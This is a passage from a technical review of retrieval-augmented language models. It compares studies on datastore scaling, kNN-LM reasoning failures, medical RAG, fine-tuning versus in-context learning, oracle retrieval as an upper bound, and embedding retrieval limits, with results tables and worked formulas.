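Both studies found that a model's own training text accounts for most of the gain from retrieval. On several other points their results differ:

| | Fang and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters | 30 million to 3 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 20 | about 1 to 150 |
| Datastore | up to 1.2 trillion tokens, 13 collections | up to 20 billion tokens, one web crawl |
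| Share of the gain kept with training text | about 83% (accuracy, smallest model) | 72–92% (perplexity, three largest models) |
| Accuracy gain as models grow | shrinks | grows |
| Accuracy on SimpleQA | large gain | almost no change |

The two ranges of model size don't overlap, so the opposite trends in accuracy may both be right. A very small model can't use the retrieved text, as Shao and colleagues saw with Pythia on MMLU. Retrieval helps more as models improve, then less once they can answer most of the questions without it. Results from Lyu and colleagues fit this later decline. Their datastore raised the average score across five benchmarks by 6.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B, and the larger model's scores on GPQA fell. But the studies use different question sets and retrievers, so a single experiment across the whole range of model sizes would be a better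 test.

The difference on SimpleQA probably comes from the datastores. Singh and colleagues stored a random sample of general web pages, which is unlikely to contain an obscure fact, while Fang and colleagues included all of Wikipedia. When Fang and colleagues added DCLM text to a datastore that already held Wikipedia, accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed. The finding that one stored token per parameter is nearly enough therefore can't be a general rule. It describes how random web text affects perplexity, and a small datastore with the right articles can help far more with rare facts.

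The results on mathematics are the hardest to reconcile. Retrieval raised Llama's score on MATH-500 by eight points, but when Singh and colleagues tried it with models of up to a billion parameters, it made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The mathematical collections in the larger datastore may explain part of this difference, since they contain worked solutions to similar problems, while the general web crawl more often returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. A word problem also usually states all the facts needed to solve it.

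## Reasoning and rules, where looking things up adds little

Many reasoning questions, unlike word problems, require stored facts as well as several steps of reasoning. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested kNN-LMs on both kinds of question to see whether their lower perplexity leads to better answers. A kNN-LM combines a language model's own prediction with the words that followed similar stored contexts.

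They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datastores. One held 610 million tokens of news, reviews and Wikipedia articles, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell when the datastore resembled the test text and rose when it didn't. For Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 10.63 without a datastore, 9.74 with the general datastore and 11.33 with the textbooks.

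On nine classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, a datastore usually brought a small gain, though some of this was luck. In one case, a model using the textbooks labelled a positive review correctly because the words it retrieved from unrelated passages happened to be positive.

The results on harder questions were mostly slightly worse with a datastore than without one:

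| Test | Llama 2 7B alone | General datastore | Textbooks | Llama 3 8B alone | General datastore | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.2 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| HotpotQA (facts from two articles) | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 41.8 | 38.3 | 41.0 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| MMLU | 39.2 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 42.7 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
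| GSM8K (word problems) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| Big-Bench Hard (puzzles) | 30.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 39.9 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much individually, but 20 of the 24 scores with a datastore are lower than the same model's score without one. The third model, Mistral 7B, changed very little, because the settings that gave it the lowest perplexity left the datastore with hardly any influence. Natural Questions is mostly a test of plain facts, so its row is little evidence about reasoning. The general datastore included only about 140 million tokens of Wikipedia, so it probably lacked many of the answers.

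Geng and colleagues also checked whether they had given the datastore the wrong weight. They started λ, the datastore's share of the prediction, at 0.5 and adjusted it to make the correct answers to some HotpotQA questions as probable as possible. λ fell almost to zero, meaning the correct answers were most probable when the model almost ignored the datastore. The same happened on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

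Retrieval sometimes replaced a correct answer with the word or number that came next in a stored passage. When asked to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the model alone correctly answered 11. The search found textbook passages in which a number came next, such as a total completion time of 10, and the combined system answered 10. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco, but the combined system answered Asda because the search found a news article in which "Asda" followed "Supermarket giant".

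### When the right answer is always among the neighbours

Geng and colleagues ran an oracle test with Llama 3 8B to find out how much of the problem came from the search. They built a datastore for each question set from its own training and test examples, so that the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours.

| Test | Perplexity, model alone | Perplexity, oracle | Score, model alone | Score, oracle |
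|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80 | 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14 | 49.85 |

Better retrieval roughly doubles two of the scores, but the system still does badly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA even when the correct answer is available to it. Geng and colleagues conclude that poor retrieval can't fully explain the failures and that kNN-LMs have a limited capacity for reasoning.

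The mixing formula offers a simpler explanation for part of this. In the main experiments, λ was never above 0.3. Suppose the model gives a wrong word a probability of 0.60 and the right word 0.01, and every neighbour supports the right word. With λ = 0.3, the right word rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.31, while the wrong word falls to 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. The right word is now about thirty times as probable as before, which greatly improves perplexity, but the system still produces the wrong word. If the oracle test used weights in the same range, the system could produce a wrong word to which the model gave a high probability, even after a perfect search.

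The high score on OpenBookQA fits this explanation. Its questions are multiple choice, so the system only has to rank a few listed answers. All of them are improbable as free text, so even a small boost can put the right one first. On the other two sets, the system has to write the answer itself, and its most probable word has to be right at each step.

### Mixing in a word and reading a passage

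A kNN-LM adds only the next word from each retrieved match to its prediction, so the network never processes the retrieved sentences. It therefore can't compare them with one another or check them against the question.

One HotpotQA question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and had a guest role in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia covers the two facts in separate paragraphs. The search found passages about the cast of *Stargate SG-1* in which the next word was a first name, and the system answered Michael Shanks instead of the correct answer, Don S. Davis. A model with both paragraphs in its input could look for the name they share.

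The oracle result therefore doesn't apply to systems that paste text into the input. The models in the ImplicitHop experiment, for instance, could combine two facts from the prompt. Geng and colleagues expect a trained retriever like RAG's to find better material.

Pasting in text still helps unevenly. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, generated questions from recent scientific papers, mostly too new for the tested models to have seen in training. They first extracted a graph of facts from the papers, then had a language model write questions about paths through it. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 72B on 863 questions about AI research:

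| Type of question | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | EvoReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| One fact with a condition | 29% | 68% | 76% |
| Several facts | 26% | 42% | 66% |
| Several facts, difficult | 24% | 29% | 53% |
| Counterfactual | 87% | 49% | 88% |
| Open-ended | 51% | 85% | 91% |

Plain retrieval more than doubled accuracy on questions about one fact but added only five points on difficult questions that combine facts. These questions require following paths through entities with many connections, which give a search many false leads, so the small gain may reflect poor retrieval as much as poor reasoning.

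The counterfactual questions change a detail, such as the method in a study, and ask how the conclusion would differ. No document states the answer, and the model did far better without documents. When Lin and colleagues supplied only neighbouring facts from the graph, the model often replied that it didn't know. Retrieved papers may have a similar effect, because the model searches them for an answer they don't contain instead of reasoning about the hypothetical case.

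EvoReasoner searches both the text and the graph, and uses intermediate reasoning steps to guide the search. It lost nothing on counterfactual questions and gained about 30 points on the difficult combinations. The comparison favours it, because the questions came from the graph it searches. But the result shows that a datastore can contribute more to reasoning than plain retrieval gets from it.

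### Medical questions

Medicine should suit retrieval, because answers depend on a large body of published facts. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, ten question sets, four retrievers and four corpora. The corpora were 16.2 million abstracts from PubMed (a database of medical research), medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and an archive of patients' questions with doctors' replies. The system put the five best matches in front of each question.

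They summarise the benefit as small and inconsistent, typically within one or two points. On questions with free-text answers, they measured how closely the wording matched a reference answer. The largest average gain was 1.18 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with PubMed. Most of it came from a set of expert questions based on PubMed articles, where the score rose from 21.65 to 27.43.

On multiple-choice exams, retrieval usually did harm:

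| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval, lowest and highest of the four corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% |

Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and corpus. The quality of the source hardly mattered. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 80.5% with medical textbooks and 80.6% with Yahoo Answers.

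Nourbakhsh and colleagues blame the reader. In their view, models make poor use of the evidence they receive, so a better retriever alone wouldn't help much. They tested this on 100 research questions with the possible answers yes, no and maybe. A judging model had confirmed that each of the four retrievers found enough information to answer every one of them. They then repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. With the BM25 retriever, accuracy was as follows:

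| Model | No retrieval | Relevant text | Relevant text and 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's 25-point gain and its 40-point fall when the unrelated documents were added are too large for that. The two Qwen models gained nothing from text that was supposed to contain the answer. This supports the idea that the model reading the retrieved text is a bottleneck, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly measured whether a model used the evidence.

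Their results may have other causes. Most of the models already answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, so retrieval had less to add. Long prompts in general also seem to have disrupted the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83% on the exams with one worked example in the prompt and 10% with ten. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The 20 unrelated documents may have done some of their damage in the same way.

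The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and none were proprietary. The pipeline did not rerank results or run a second search. The study is good evidence that a standard retrieval setup can make an older open model perform worse, but weaker evidence about what current systems can do with medical literature.

Whether a question tests facts or reasoning doesn't predict these results. Retrieval mostly lowered scores on medical exams, even though they are full of facts, while Fang and colleagues found larger gains in science and mathematics than in the humanities.

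### Similarity and rules

Some researchers instead argue that lookup generalises by similarity, because it finds stored cases that resemble the new one, while training extracts abstract rules that also apply to inputs unlike any seen before. On this view, a doctor with a filing cabinet of past cases would still be a novice until practice had changed how the doctor thinks.

The first half of the argument describes a kNN-LM well, since its neighbours vote according to their distance. It is less clear that it describes a language model that reads retrieved text. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, designed a test that separates the two kinds of generalisation. Suppose that a learner sees three labelled objects:

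| Object | Label |
|---|---|
| red circle | dax |
| red square | dax |
| blue square | wug |
| blue circle | ? |

Colour alone explains the labels, so a learner that follows the simplest rule calls the blue circle a wug. A learner that classifies by similarity has no clear answer, because the blue circle shares its shape with one dax and its colour with the wug.

Small transformers trained from scratch behaved as the argument predicts. They followed the rule completely when they had learned the labels in training, but chose each of the two labels about equally often when the labelled examples were in the input.

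However, a language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule when the examples were in its input. Models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters followed it less, and the smallest relied almost entirely on similarity. Chan and colleagues also found that a small transformer would follow rules in context if its training sequences had required it to. Training can therefore overcome the tendency to generalise by similarity, and large models had already partly done so by 2022.

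### An invented procedure

Rules in real use are more complicated than a choice between colour and shape. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure called the *derivatoid*, which transforms a mathematical expression much as taking a derivative does but with different rules:

| Expression | Original | Derivatoid |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | bˣ | xᵇ |
| Logarithm | log_b(x) | log_b(log_b(x)) |
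| Sine | sin(x) | meep(x) |
| Product | u · v | v · u + u′ · v′ |

Here u′ and v′ are the derivatoids of u and v. To transform 35ˣ · sin(x), one swaps the two factors and adds the product of their derivatoids, which gives sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x).

The model received solved examples, either in its input or through fine-tuning, but not the rules. Some combinations appeared only in the test. The examples might multiply exponentials by polynomials and logarithms by sines, while the test multiplied exponentials by logarithms.

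With only a few examples, the model did better when they were in its input than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the input made little difference, whereas fine-tuning on more examples steadily improved performance. New combinations were about as easy as new examples of familiar combinations. They should have been harder for a learner that relied on similarity to whole stored cases, so this result counts against the argument.

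The result is preliminary, though, and the scoring was lenient. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the correct output appeared in the model's answer in the right order. Half of the correct output for a product is the two original factors swapped, so a model could score well without knowing most of the rules.

Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each answer began with a sentence naming the types of function involved. Placing the same sentence after the answer didn't help. The model probably benefited from writing the sentence during the test, before applying the rules, rather than from storing the rules differently in its weights.

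### Formal languages

The clearest results in favour of weights come from artificial grammars. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of learning on *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. They used 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters. One of the languages is built from short sequences such as 3 1, 8 7 and 6 5, and further rules fix the orders they may occur in. The sequence 3 1 8 7 6 5 is a valid part of a string, but 3 1 8 7 6 6 isn't.

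Predicting valid strings well doesn't prove that a model has learned the grammar, because invalid strings may become more probable too. The researchers therefore tested whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the input, scores ranged from below 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B to above 0.75 for Qwen 2.5 7B. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning usually scored higher than in-context learning, although the gap was small for three models with about 7 billion parameters.

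The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed some rules of the grammar before the test. Both methods then performed about equally well, and they did well only on the language with the fewest changes. This result is weak evidence about abstraction, because a learner that had mastered the original rules would be wrong wherever those rules had changed.

Their test with different symbols is more informative, because replacing the digits with letters or with tokens that are rare in ordinary text leaves the grammar the same. Performance in context varied considerably with the symbols and was worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning was more stable. A model that extracted only the abstract rule from its input wouldn't be so sensitive to the choice of symbols. The result fits Gemini's difficulty with nonsense words in a long input.

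These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and they had no chance to write out their reasoning. The experiment measures how well a model learns a pattern from raw strings, and weights are better for that.

### The claimed ceiling on new combinations

The argument about similarity and rules also has a mathematical form, which is supposed to show that better retrieval can't close the gap. Take a field with k concepts and a rule that assigns a result to every pair of them, as when two drugs interact. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. A datastore holds the results for n of them, and the system always answers those correctly. On all other pairs, its reader is right at most a fraction a of the time. The accuracy over all pairs can then be no higher than:

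[n + (N − n) · a] / N

To reach a target accuracy T above a, the datastore needs at least this many solved pairs:

n = N · (T − a) / (1 − a)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the reader gets 20% of new pairs right, the datastore must hold 4,641 pairs to reach 95% accuracy overall. With 200 concepts it must hold 18,657, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of concepts. If a learner finds the rule, the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is, not on how many concepts there are.

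An artificial example makes the contrast as large as possible. The concepts are numbers, and the rule multiplies two of them, adds a hidden constant c and takes the remainder after division by 97. If 5 and 8 give 52, then c must be 12, since 5 × 8 = 40. One solved pair is therefore enough to work out all the others.

The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumed value of a. If the reader gets 90% of new pairs right, the datastore in the first example needs 2,475 pairs instead of 4,641. At 95% it needs none, and there is no ceiling. The formula therefore can't show that readers fail on new combinations; that has to be measured for each model and task.

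The artificial example counts against the argument if the model that retrieves can also reason. Such a model can retrieve the solved pair, subtract 40 from 52, and apply the constant to any other pair. It has to know the general form of the rule, but the calculation assumes the same knowledge for the learner that uses weights, because it assumes that the true rule belongs to a limited family which that learner can search.

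The argument also assumes that training finds the rule. The experiments on combined facts give reason to doubt this. The models that Karmim and colleagues trained learned associations about particular people instead, which is the weakness the argument attributes to lookup.

How well a reader handles new combinations also depends on its training. In the codebook experiment, retrieval hardly helped a model that had never seen a document in which a definition was given and then used.

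The calculation also assumes that the datastore holds only solved cases. Real datastores also contain textbooks and manuals, which state rules outright, and one such page could cover every pair. Neither the derivatoid experiment nor the formal-language experiment tested this. The derivatoid rules fit in two short tables, and one of the grammars has 21 rules, so either set would fit easily in a model's input.

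A rule that exists only in retrieved text has a lasting disadvantage, because the system has to find it and the reader model has to work through it again for every question. If the search misses the page, the system can't apply the rule, whereas a rule learned in the weights needs no search.

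## Oracle retrieval as an upper bound

Oracle retrieval removes search errors from a test. Any remaining errors come from the reader, and the score estimates how well the same reader would do with a perfect search.

Models can answer far more questions with oracle retrieval than with a real retriever. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests models on difficult research questions with a fixed collection of web documents. According to *CORE* (2026), the test has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, some chosen because they look relevant but don't help. GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the questions correctly when it searched with the word-matching retriever BM25, and 93.49% when its prompt contained every document labelled as relevant. Human annotators checked the questions it still missed and confirmed that the documents were enough to answer them.

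The 79-point gap applies to one model with one retriever. It includes the model's mistakes as well as the search engine's, because a model that searches for itself has to choose its queries and decide when to stop.

### Different experiments under one name

Researchers use the word "oracle" for experiments that guarantee quite different things:

| Design | What the experimenter guarantees | What can still go wrong |
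|---|---|---|
| Right document in training and test | The input always includes a useful document, and the reader learns under that condition | reading |
| Gold document at test only | An existing reader receives the document labelled as right | reading, or a poor label |
| Restricted search | The search covers only the right document or page | picking the passage, reading |
| Answer among the neighbours, as in the kNN-LM test by Geng and colleagues | At least one retrieved entry holds the right answer | combining the entries with the model's own prediction |
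| Query that contains the answer | The search terms point towards the answer | a datastore without the right document, a poor match, reading |
| Ideal retrieval in pretraining | Each training passage comes with a paraphrase of itself | not applicable, because the test uses no retrieval |

Lampinen and colleagues supplied the right document during training as well as at test time, so their results show what a model can learn to do when retrieval always works. BrowseComp-Plus measures what an existing reader model does when given the right documents. Lampinen and colleagues say they deliberately set aside the problem of finding the right memory, which they expect to limit the benefit in practice.

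Restricting the search shows where retrieval errors occur but doesn't remove them all. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) first limits the search to the right company filing, then to the right pages within it. If the score rises sharply at the first step, the system had been searching in the wrong filings, whereas a rise only at the second step means it had trouble finding the right page.

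Singh and colleagues ran the same search over the same datastore with the question alone, with the question and its answer choices, and with the correct answer included. Retrieval brought modest gains on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, especially when the query was closer to the answer. It made little difference on GSM8K or on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage.

They describe queries that include the correct answer as an approximate upper bound. The true limit could be much higher, because their datastore held a random sample of web pages, and no query can find a document that isn't there. Including the answer can also retrieve the wrong passages. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) warns that searching for the answer alone may return unrelated passages that contain it. For example, a search for "Ilse Varnhem" might return her obituary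 instead of the sentence about the Korrin lighthouse.

### Ideal retrieval during pretraining

In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) studied how perfect retrieval during training affects a model's weights. They trained a model to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia passages. Instead of a retrieved document, the model received a paraphrase of the full passage, written by another language model. The paraphrase gave the same facts in different words, so the model could look up the missing information but could rarely copy whole phrases.

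The training text was about 400 million words from the most visited 10% of English Wikipedia articles. Samuel and colleagues trained models of three sizes, from 8.5 to 98 million parameters, with and without the paraphrases. They also trained two models of the largest size to imitate a retriever that makes mistakes, replacing 25% of the paraphrases with random text for one and 50% for the other.

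They then removed retrieval to test the language model by itself. Simply disconnecting the paraphrases made the model perform badly, because the network had come to depend on that input. The researchers therefore put a simple linear layer in its place and trained only that layer. These are the results for the largest size, where higher is better in every row:

| Test, without retrieval | Trained without paraphrases | Trained with 50% random text | Trained with paraphrases only |
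|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from Wikipedia (T-REx) | 53.6 | 49.1 | 41.5 |
| Facts from SQuAD | 32.1 | 23.2 | 15.8 |
| Sentence structure (linear probe) | 78.1 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| Grammatical sentences (BLiMP) | 82.9 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Word from a long passage (LAMBADA) | 46.0 | 43.2 | 37.5 |

The model stored fewer facts the more reliable retrieval was in training. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the network used the freed capacity for grammar, although the gains were small and the BLiMP score rose by only 0.3 points. The model also got worse at using long passages, which they attribute partly to its reliance on the paraphrase. They caution that models with billions of parameters might behave differently.

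This experiment shows that a model trained with perfect retrieval has fewer stored facts to fall back on when a search fails, a weakness that a high oracle score can hide. It doesn't give an upper bound, because the test used no retrieval.

### From the ceiling to an expected score

Let r be the probability that the system finds the document it needs. Let a₁ be the reader's accuracy when it has that document and a₀ its accuracy when the search has failed. Then:

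accuracy = r · a₁ + (1 − r) · a₀

An oracle experiment always gives the model the documents it needs. This sets the retrieval success rate, r, to 1 and measures a₁, the model's accuracy when it has those documents. Suppose a real system has r = 0.6 and a₁ = 0.9, and its accuracy without the documents, a₀, is 0.2. Its overall accuracy would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, well below the ceiling of 0.90. If a question needs two documents and the system finds each independently with probability 0.6, it finds both only 36% of the time. Accuracy then falls to about 0.45, assuming that one document alone is no better than none.

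We can estimate all three values from the PopQA results for GPT-3 with the Contriever retriever. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for about 42% of the questions. GPT-3 answered about 84% of these correctly and about 10% of the others, which gives an overall accuracy of 41%. Without retrieval, it answered about 22% of those other questions correctly, so retrieving a paragraph that lacked the answer cut its accuracy on them by about half.

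This means that a₀ can be lower than closed-book accuracy, and a high oracle score doesn't guarantee that retrieval is worth using. If closed-book accuracy is c, and lies between a₀ and a₁, retrieval helps only when:

r > (c − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

With c = 0.4 and the same a₁ and a₀ as in the first example, the search has to succeed more than about 29% of the time.

In other cases a₀ is surprisingly high. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the input text was *sufficient*, meaning it contained enough information for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

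Even when the text was insufficient to answer a question, the leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Sometimes the answer was already in their weights, and sometimes they guessed between two options or combined part of the text with a stored fact. But retrieval also made the models less likely to decline when they should have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

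Multiplying the average r by the average a₁ can also give the wrong result, because documents that are easy to find may also be easy to use. Suppose half the questions have r = 1 and a₁ = 1, and the other half have r = 0.2 and a₁ = 0.8. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.9, but with a₀ = 0.2 the accuracy is 0.66 instead of the 0.62 calculated from the averages.

### When the ceiling is too low or too high

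A real system can beat an oracle if the labelled documents aren't the most useful ones. *Thought-Retriever* (2026) describes a system that stores short conclusions a model has drawn from its reading, instead of the raw text. On AcademicEval, a set of tasks based on academic papers, its answers beat those of an oracle given the labelled passages in more than half of the comparisons. Both used the same reader and input length. The raw passages were very repetitive, while the stored conclusions fitted more information into the same space.

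Labelled passages may also leave out part of what the reader needs. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) measures how many sub-questions a long answer covers. With the labelled passages, the system reached coverage scores of 64.6 and 61.8, whereas a human-written summary answered over 90% of the sub-questions. Joren and colleagues found a similar problem in MuSiQue, a test whose questions combine two to four facts. Each question comes with 20 passages, but their sorting model classified the text as insufficient for 55.4% of them.

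The upper bound is higher when a better model reads the documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B scored 83.25% when given all the relevant documents, about ten points less than GPT-4.1. For 50 of the questions Qwen3-32B got wrong, the documents exceeded its input limit. Without those questions, its score would be about 89%, so roughly half of the gap comes from input length.

An oracle score can also overestimate how well a reader will perform with real search results. Lampinen and colleagues chose most of their distractors at random, so a reader could often rule them out by checking the codebook's identifier. The wrong documents that a real retriever returns tend to resemble the right one. A reader that has always received a useful document may also never have learned to ignore a useless one. RETAIN's trained reader had this weakness when used without the relevance check.

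The rule that selects the text may also reveal the answer. When Samuel and colleagues supplied retrieved text during the LAMBADA test, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, but that text contained the missing word. The maze oracle gave a milder form of the same help by choosing paths that began nearby. One way to check for a leak is to delete the sentence that supports the answer and run the reader again. If the score stays well above the closed-book score, something else in the selected text is helping.

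### How a question matches its source

The main weakness of parametric memory on reversed questions hardly affects a retriever, as a simplified version of BM25 shows. For each word that a question and a stored sentence share, it adds ln(N/n) to the sentence's score, where N is the number of stored sentences and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore raise the score most, and word order has no effect.

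Suppose that the datastore holds a million sentences. "Korrin" and "Varnhem" each occur in two of them, "Ilse" and "lighthouse" in 1,000, and forms of "design" and "stand" in 10,000. If we leave out very common words such as "the" and "on", the scores are:

| Question | Sentence it needs | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the Korrin lighthouse? | Ilse Varnhem designed the Korrin lighthouse | designed, Korrin, lighthouse | 24.6 |
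| On which island does Ilse Varnhem's lighthouse stand? | Ilse Varnhem designed the Korrin lighthouse | Ilse, Varnhem, lighthouse | 26.9 |
| On which island does Ilse Varnhem's lighthouse stand? | The Korrin lighthouse stands on Osmer | lighthouse, stand | 11.5 |

The rare names "Korrin" and "Varnhem" account for most of the two high scores. The sentence about Osmer shares no rare name with its question. "The lighthouse stands on a rocky island" would outscore it, because that sentence also contains the word "island".

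Reversed questions are easy to match only when they contain something distinctive. "Who was born in London?" reverses a fact about one person but matches every sentence about someone born there.

### What a single vector can represent

Most current retrievers compare embeddings instead of words, and they can fail even when a question names exactly what to look for. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simple test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Two people match each query.

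The queries resemble reversed questions, because each document lists the things a person likes and the queries are for finding the people who like a given thing. BM25 came close to a perfect score, while the best embedding models had difficulty placing even 20% of the right documents in their top 100, possibly because a single vector has to represent up to 50 unrelated likes. The vector for a 900-token chunk likewise has to represent every fact in the chunk.

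Weller and colleagues also proved a limit on what vectors can do. Suppose that a search over n documents must be able to return any possible set of k documents. Each set needs a query vector that scores its documents above all the others, by a margin of at least 2γ. The query vectors for different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for only a limited number of them. With C(n, k) for the number of possible sets, this gives:

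d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With a margin of 0.2 and a million documents, the minimum embedding size is 12 dimensions for sets of two documents, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000. The bound therefore matters for queries with very many correct results, but it can't explain why a search misses one of the two sentences about a lighthouse.

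It doesn't explain the LIMIT results either. Weller and colleagues solved a version with only 46 documents using 12-dimensional vectors that they adjusted directly to the test. Real embedding models couldn't solve it, even with far more dimensions. Training one of them on similar examples raised the share of right documents in its top ten only from near zero to 2.8%.

Later theoretical work suggests that dimension matters even less. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) concludes that embedding retrieval doesn't need a high dimension to perform optimally. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that retrievers often do far worse on realistic tests than the arrangement of their document vectors would allow. It argues that learning where to place the query can be the hard part, so better training methods might help more than longer vectors.

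Other kinds of search have different weaknesses. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the Qwen3 embedding model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with the 46 documents in its input, but a language model can't read a whole datastore for every question. Reranking the results of a search that takes little compute is a common compromise, though a reranker can't recover a document the search missed.

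### Interference between similar memories

Search also gets harder as a datastore fills with similar items. In *The Interference Gap*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured this by storing one, two, four or eight facts about each person and searching with the person's name. They counted a search as correct if the intended fact came first. Accuracy for DPR, an embedding retriever from 2020, fell from 94.1% with one fact to 76.3% with two, 58.2% with four and 44.7% with eight. HippoRAG, which links names in a graph, lost accuracy more slowly.

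These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. A name alone doesn't show which of eight facts someone wants, whereas "What did Ilse Varnhem design?" does. Also, a system that passes five results to its reader doesn't need the right one to come first. Guo and colleagues found that people were less affected than DPR, but their participants judged whether they had seen complete sentences before, which is a different task.

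Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, argue that some interference is unavoidable in any memory that searches by similarity of meaning. In a simplified version of their argument, each new item has a small probability p of landing close enough to an old one to compete with it. The probability that no competitor has appeared after m new items is about exp(−pm), which falls towards zero as the memory grows. If p is one in 10,000, it is 37% after 10,000 new items and under 1% after 50,000. However, a competitor does little harm if the system retrieves both items and the reader can tell them apart.

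They also found signs of interference in weights. Qwen2.5-7B's closed-book accuracy on PopQA was 25.7% for questions with 50 to 200 near neighbours and 11.3% for those with more than 1,000. This is only a correlation, and the questions with many neighbours may also have been about more obscure subjects. BM25 showed no interference in their tests, but its results agreed with those of a search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries.

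### Finding every document

These search errors hurt multi-step questions most because one missing document can prevent an answer. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues tested this in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), using questions that each need two to four facts from 609 news articles. They split the articles into 6,296 chunks and ranked the chunks with an OpenAI embedding model. The search found at least one needed passage far more often than it found all of them.

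In a pilot with 50 questions, the top four results included all the needed passages for only 14% of the questions. This test is strict, because a question that needs four separate passages fails if even one of the four results is wrong. With r = 0.14 and the earlier values of 0.9 and 0.2 for a₁ and a₀, a system would be right about 30% of the time, despite its high oracle score.

Retrieving more documents raises r but improves the answers only up to a point. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) reports that the labelled documents typically ranked between seventh and thirteenth, so a system that takes the top five would often miss them. Yet accuracy levelled off at around five to ten documents. Each extra document may supply the missing fact, but it also adds text for the reader to ignore, which can lower a₁.

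## Getting the same generalisation from weights

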